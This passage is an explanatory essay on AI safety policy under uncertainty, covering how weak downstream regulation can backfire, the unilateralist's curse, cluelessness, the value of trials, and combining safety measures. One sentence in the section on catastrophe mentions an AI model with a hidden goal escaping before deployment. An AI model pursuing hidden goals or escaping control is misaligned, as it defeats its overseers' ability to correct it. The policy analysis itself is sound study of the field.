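A rule can also backfire among companies that stay where they are. Large developers often sell their models to other companies, which adapt them for uses such as summarizing doctors' notes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers choose carefully which of these companies to regulate and use constraints across the whole system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in July 2026) shows how a rule can backfire if it covers only the company that adapts the model.

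In the simplest version of the model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The upstream developer then builds a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety, and the downstream company can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it contributes, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

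Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the companies split it equally, and both have a cost parameter of 1. Their profits are then:

upstream profit = final safety − (upstream contribution)²

downstream profit = final safety − (downstream contribution)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until another small amount would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1.0 and each company earns 0.75.

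Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.8, which is below the product's current level of 1.0. The upstream developer can now do no safety work and leave the downstream company to supply all 0.8. The downstream company accepts a profit of 0.16 because it would otherwise earn nothing. The upstream developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80, since it receives half the revenue without doing any safety work. The product's safety falls to 0.8.

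The same calculation gives the results of other rules:

| Safety floor | Upstream contribution | Downstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 downstream | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 downstream | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 upstream | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
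| 0.5 upstream and 0.8 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 upstream and 1.2 downstream | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A downstream floor below 0.75 changes nothing, because the upstream developer earns more by contributing as before. Between 0.75 and 1.0, the floor makes the product less safe. Above 1.0, it makes the product safer but leaves the downstream company with no profit.

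Adding an upstream floor of 0.5 prevents the backfire because the developer can no longer withdraw its contribution. The downstream company then chooses to exceed its own floor, as it did without regulation. Slightly higher floors on both companies make the product safer and leave both better off. Each company's safety work raises the other's revenue, but neither considers this when deciding how much to do. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

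Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as each company gets some of the revenue, some weak safety floor on the downstream company makes the product less safe. The range of harmful floors narrows as the downstream company's share grows. They also simulated companies that choose performance as well as safety. In an example with three downstream companies, a rule on those companies alone made the products of two of them less safe.

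In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will have to inspect the ingredients. Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

### Why the result may not extend to catastrophe

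The model is about product safety, and several of its assumptions fit catastrophe badly. Customers in the model pay for every unit of safety, which is why an unregulated developer invests in it at all. Real customers may pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they have much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If a developer already does little to prevent catastrophe, it has little to cut back in response to a weak downstream rule.

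The model also treats upstream and downstream safety work as interchangeable. A company that sells a tool for summarizing medical notes can check its product for errors, but it can't correct a hidden goal in the underlying AI model or stop that AI model from escaping before anyone has bought it. A developer that did less to prevent such dangers couldn't count on its customers to make up the difference. A downstream rule might still give the developer an excuse to do less, but the model's calculation wouldn't explain that.

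The laws in California, New York and Illinois also apply to frontier developers, and the EU AI Act places duties on both levels. In the example above, a floor on the upstream developer alone raises safety. The result is therefore a stronger argument against regulating the uses of AI but not general-purpose models than against any of these four laws.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) worries that weak laws on frontier developers may also do harm by making legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem. But weak laws could make strong ones easier to pass by setting up agencies and exposing dangerous incidents. The studies Dickens reviewed don't settle which effect is larger. Dickens would prefer an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but still thinks weak laws do more good than harm.

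Dickens also warns that a law requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks may lead them to write frameworks that demand very little. The Future of Life Institute's index offers some evidence for and against this. As legal deadlines approached, five leading developers published fuller frameworks, but some of these lack measurable limits or independent audits. Four of the five had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The laws didn't prevent this, but they may not have caused it either, since some of the four blamed their competitors.

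## How should people act when they cannot tell whether a measure helps or harms?

A government writing a rule or a researcher about to publish a method has to decide before anyone knows whether the measure will backfire. People who think AI is dangerous disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. Some want an overwhelming case for doing anything that might speed up AI. Others want to estimate the harm from speeding it up and weigh that against the benefit, as they would with any other harm.

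### How strong should the case be?

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* takes the stricter view. It compares advancing AI capabilities to stealing, which may sometimes be necessary but needs more than a plausible argument to justify it. One reason it gives is that advancing capabilities brings money and prestige, so people easily find arguments for doing it. The other is that any group can go ahead without asking the others.

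A commenter who had worked on safety at DeepMind and another research center doubted the first reason. The commenter thought many safety researchers feel the opposite pressure, because their colleagues look down on capability work and they don't want to contribute to a disaster. The commenter also wanted critics to show that the harm is large instead of arguing about the burden of proof.

Declining to act has consequences too. In the earlier example, a measure with a 30 percent chance of backfiring still had an expected efficacy of 4 percent. Anyone who rejects it because the case for it isn't overwhelming gives up that expected reduction in risk.

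A higher standard makes sense if people's estimates are too favorable. If the true chance of backfire is usually 50 percent when advocates put it at 30 percent, the expected benefit in the example disappears. Self-interest could cause such errors, but so could having many groups free to act, even if every group is honest.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe several groups that each want to do what is best for everyone. Each group estimates the value of a measure and acts if its estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error.

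Suppose the measure is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the measure is good. If n groups judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

chance that someone acts = 1 − 0.841^n

This comes to 29 percent for two groups, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and its estimate is likely to be further from the truth when there are more groups.

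The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be an example. In 1939 he realized that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. His reasoning resembles that of people who founded AI companies because they feared what others would build.

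The 82 percent figure assumes that the groups make independent errors. AI safety researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If shared mistakes account for half the variance in their errors, the chance that at least one of ten groups acts falls to about 54 percent. But shared mistakes are harder to correct, because consulting other groups is less likely to reveal them.

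### Who should decide?

Groups can try to avoid the unilateralist's curse by sharing their evidence, but this may not settle the disagreement, and it doesn't help if they are afraid to spread the evidence itself. Each group can instead estimate how good the measure would be if everyone else had judged it less favorably. Sensible auction bidders similarly bid less because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. A group can also keep its own opinion but defer to a law, a vote or its best guess about how a vote would go.

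Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a group's estimate of an action's value should be before the group acts, assuming that true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate should be above 0.54 when two groups can act, and above 1 when four can.

The table applies several rules to ten groups, using the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful measure (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a helpful measure (+1) goes ahead |
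|---|---|---|
| Any group acts if its estimate is above 0 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Any group acts if its estimate is above 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| One chosen group decides | 16% | 84% |
| More than half must approve | 0.2% | 99% |
| Any group can block | Almost 0% | 18% |

Raising the bar from 0 to 1 stops most of the harmful measures but almost none of the helpful ones, because at least one of the ten groups will nearly always be optimistic enough about a helpful measure to act. This is a good argument for the stricter standard only when several groups could take the same step. If only one group could act, a bar of 1 would make it reject half of the helpful measures in the table.

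A researcher who learns that several other teams have found the same method and decided not to publish it should become more doubtful about publishing. The other teams' silence is much weaker evidence against publishing if they just haven't got round to it.

Voting does best in the table, and scientists have sometimes managed to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

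A vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought using it would be a mistake. Many people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build have not founded companies to build it, so a vote among frontier developers would probably favor continuing to build it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that everyone affected might deserve a vote, and that a participant who won't accept the result might not deserve one.

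### When any group can block a good measure

The curse also works in reverse when a measure needs everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic group decides. If ten groups must cooperate, a helpful measure with a value of +1 has an 82 percent chance of failing because at least one group thinks it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto that each permanent member of the UN Security Council holds.

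If a worldwide pause in AI development requires every leading developer to join, any one of them can block it. Demanding overwhelming evidence would make agreement even harder. If each of ten developers joined only when its estimate was above 1, the chance that all of them would agree to the helpful measure would fall from 18 to 0.1 percent. A high bar therefore suits steps that anyone can take alone, such as publishing a method, but not steps that require everyone's agreement.

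Some people doubt that the curse should make anyone more cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention it when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because most people were too deferential.

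The historical record is a poor guide to catastrophe because nobody would be left to record a unilateral act that killed everyone. But it does support letting individuals reveal dangers, as whistleblowers do, even if others would rather keep those dangers secret.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The analysis of the curse applies when each group can estimate a measure's value and be right on average. For some decisions, people may have no good way to estimate this. In *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's consequences.

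Simple cluelessness affects even trivial choices. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and that may change which children they conceive and so the rest of history. One of those children might become a murderous dictator, but refraining from helping could just as easily lead to one. Greaves argues that people should give these two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out in expectation and leave the ordinary reasons for helping.

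People face complex cluelessness when they have systematic reasons to expect an action to do good, different systematic reasons to expect it to do harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and others that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror each other, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

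There are reasons to expect most AI safety measures to both help and harm. Preference training, for example, gave researchers a method to build on, but it also made chatbots easier to sell. We can't infer the size of one effect from the size of the other. Having arguments on both sides doesn't justify putting the chance of backfire at 50 percent, because that estimate needs evidence as much as any other.

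One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose someone thinks the chance of backfire is between 30 and 60 percent, and the possible gain and harm are both 10 percent. The measure's expected efficacy then lies between −2 and 4 percent, so it is unclear whether the measure helps or harms on balance. Greaves considers a rule that would permit either choice and another that would permit neither. She finds it more promising to say that there is no definite answer about which choices are permitted. This would explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

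But she isn't sure how serious the problem is. People face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most still make a choice, using their judgment. Perhaps a rational person should just settle on a probability and act on it.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even helping someone across the road may have systematic effects, for instance if she tells her grandchildren and they become kinder.

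Anthony DiGiovanni similarly argues that we have no justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing, or the reverse, because neither is better under every reasonable view of how the future could go. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead. This rule gives an answer more often, but it still results in a tie between pausing and continuing.

Others reply that people never know all the possible consequences of their actions, so the argument would undermine ordinary decisions too. DiGiovanni answers that ordinary decisions differonly in degree. People can ignore consequences they haven't thought of when they choose lunch, but not when they try to improve the whole future.

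His conclusion depends heavily on that goal. Judging a measure by all its effects on the future requires views on questions such as the moral status of AI systems and what humanity would do if it spread through space. Judging whether a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe is also hard, but it avoids many of those questions, and evidence can help.

In remarks to 80,000 Hours about his own work, Holden Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 odds of doing good might be reasonable for someone with a modest goal. For the large goals that draw most people to AI safety, he said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that similar doubts led Jesse Clifton to step down in 2025 as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization.

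Karnofsky's odds were about his ultimate impact, which is broader than the probability of catastrophe, so they are not an estimate of how often safety measures backfire. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause. He advises people choosing among projects that look about equally promising to pick the one that suits them best. This is sensible when nobody can rank the projects, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to start a project that may do serious harm.

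### Learning the sign first

People who can't tell whether a measure helps may be able to find out before they commit to it. If a trial could reliably show whether the measure in the earlier example was harmful, people could drop it in the 30 percent of cases where it would raise the risk. Its expected efficacy would then rise from 4 to 7 percent:

expected efficacy with a perfect trial = 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0% = 7%

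The trial is most valuable when the measure is about as likely to harm as to help.

| Chance of backfire | Expected efficacy if adopted untested | Expected efficacy with a perfect trial | Gain over the best choice without a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| 30% | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| 50% | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| 70% | −4% | 3% | 3 points |

In the last row, the best choice without a trial is to reject the measure, so the gain is counted from zero.

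Real trials sometimes give wrong results. Suppose the chance of backfire is 30 percent, and a trial identifies 80 percent of harmful measures but wrongly rejects 10 percent of helpful ones. Following the trial's results gives an expected efficacy of 5.7 percent, which is still better than adopting the measure untested. If the trial identifies only half of the harmful measures and rejects 30 percent of the helpful ones, the expected efficacy falls to 3.4 percent, which is worse than adopting the measure untested.

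A trial also takes time. In the 30 percent case, waiting for a perfect trial is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the measure's benefit by less than about 43 percent. Someone preparing for AI that may be only months away could easily lose more than that.

A useful trial has to reveal the harm early and on a small scale. Testing a single model before and after a measure is applied can do this for some kinds of capability spillover. A legislature can give a law an end date and watch whether developers move their work elsewhere, but this trial is less conclusive because companies may respond differently to a rule they expect to last.

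Effects on the AI race are much harder to test. Nobody can found a small, temporary version of a frontier AI company to learn how rivals would react to a large one. False reassurance is also hard to test, because a safeguard may make company leaders overconfident only after it has worked well for years.

Any trial of a safety measure has to rely on indirect signs, because a catastrophe gives no usable feedback. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* describes one result, "hidden failure", in which a safety project attracts users, funding and citations while doing nothing about the risk or making it worse. The popularity of a safety project, like that of ChatGPT, shows only that people want what it offers.

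### When the harm cannot be undone

People should run trials before taking any step that nobody can reverse. In 1859, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and by the time the harm was obvious, nobody could reverse the decision.

Publishing a method or a model's weights is hard to undo. A government can repeal a law more easily, but a developer that has built data centers abroad in response may not bring them home. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even reversible mistakes do damage before people notice them, and that groups who disagree may waste effort undoing one another's work.

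If researchers hold back an untested method, someone else might publish it first, but this isn't always a reason to hurry. In the example, if there is a 50 percent chance of that happening before a perfect trial ends, waiting still has an expected efficacy of 5.5 percent, halfway between 4 and 7, before counting any harm from delay.

Delay can also be irreversible. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and finds that pausing late in development can't make up for having exceeded the ceiling earlier. If a safeguard must be ready before dangerous AI arrives, waiting to be certain whether it helps or harms may mean never using it.

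### Protection before danger

When the overall effects of measures are uncertain, one way to choose among them is differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. People who disagree about whether faster AI progress is good can still agree on a measure that improves protection without changing the pace of AI much. For example, wastewater monitoring helps contain an outbreak but doesn't help anyone create a virus.

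Gan gives an extreme example for AI, in which a lab spends all its compute on safety research before it resumes work on capabilities. Because compute keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can match the original pace of development with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe under this plan is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as the scenario normally assumes.

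Under the policy, customers get no service for two years and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario normally assumes, the lab could work on safety first for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 percent over five years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable, even to people who already support the policy.

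If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario normally assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling without delaying AI by more than a year. A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research is therefore can't be sure of meeting both limits.

Differential development, as a rule for choosing measures, works best against capability spillover and the effects of speed. It works less well against risk compensation and displacement, which even a purely protective measure can cause. The rule can also be too strict, because a measure with some spillover may be worth far more than one with none, as Christiano's comparison of two projects showed.

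### Combining measures

People who can't tell which measures will backfire may want to support several. Suppose one large measure has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by 10 percent and a 30 percent chance of raising it by 10 percent. On average, it would lower the risk by 4 percent. Ten small measures, each with a tenth of the effect and the same chance of backfiring, would have the same average effect if their effects add up. But if they fail independently, the chance that they raise the risk overall is only about 5 percent, compared with 30 percent for the large measure.

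Combining measures this way makes the result more predictable but no better on average. It doesn't help someone who cares only about the expected probability of catastrophe, but a cautious donor or government benefits a good deal and may also learn which measures to expand.

The benefit disappears if the measures share a cause of failure. Ten methods that all make AI easier to sell may backfire together if faster development is dangerous. If they succeed or fail together, the chance of making things worse is 30 percent again. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If there is a 20 percent chance that one shared cause makes all ten backfire, the chance of harm can't fall below 20 percent, however many similar measures people add.

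Measures that rely on safety research are likely to fail together if that research is unproductive. Requiring labs to do more of it would then achieve nothing, whereas an early pause would still lower the risk in Gan's model. A government unsure whether safety research works would therefore get more protection from combining an early pause with one research program than from funding ten programs that all depend on the research working.
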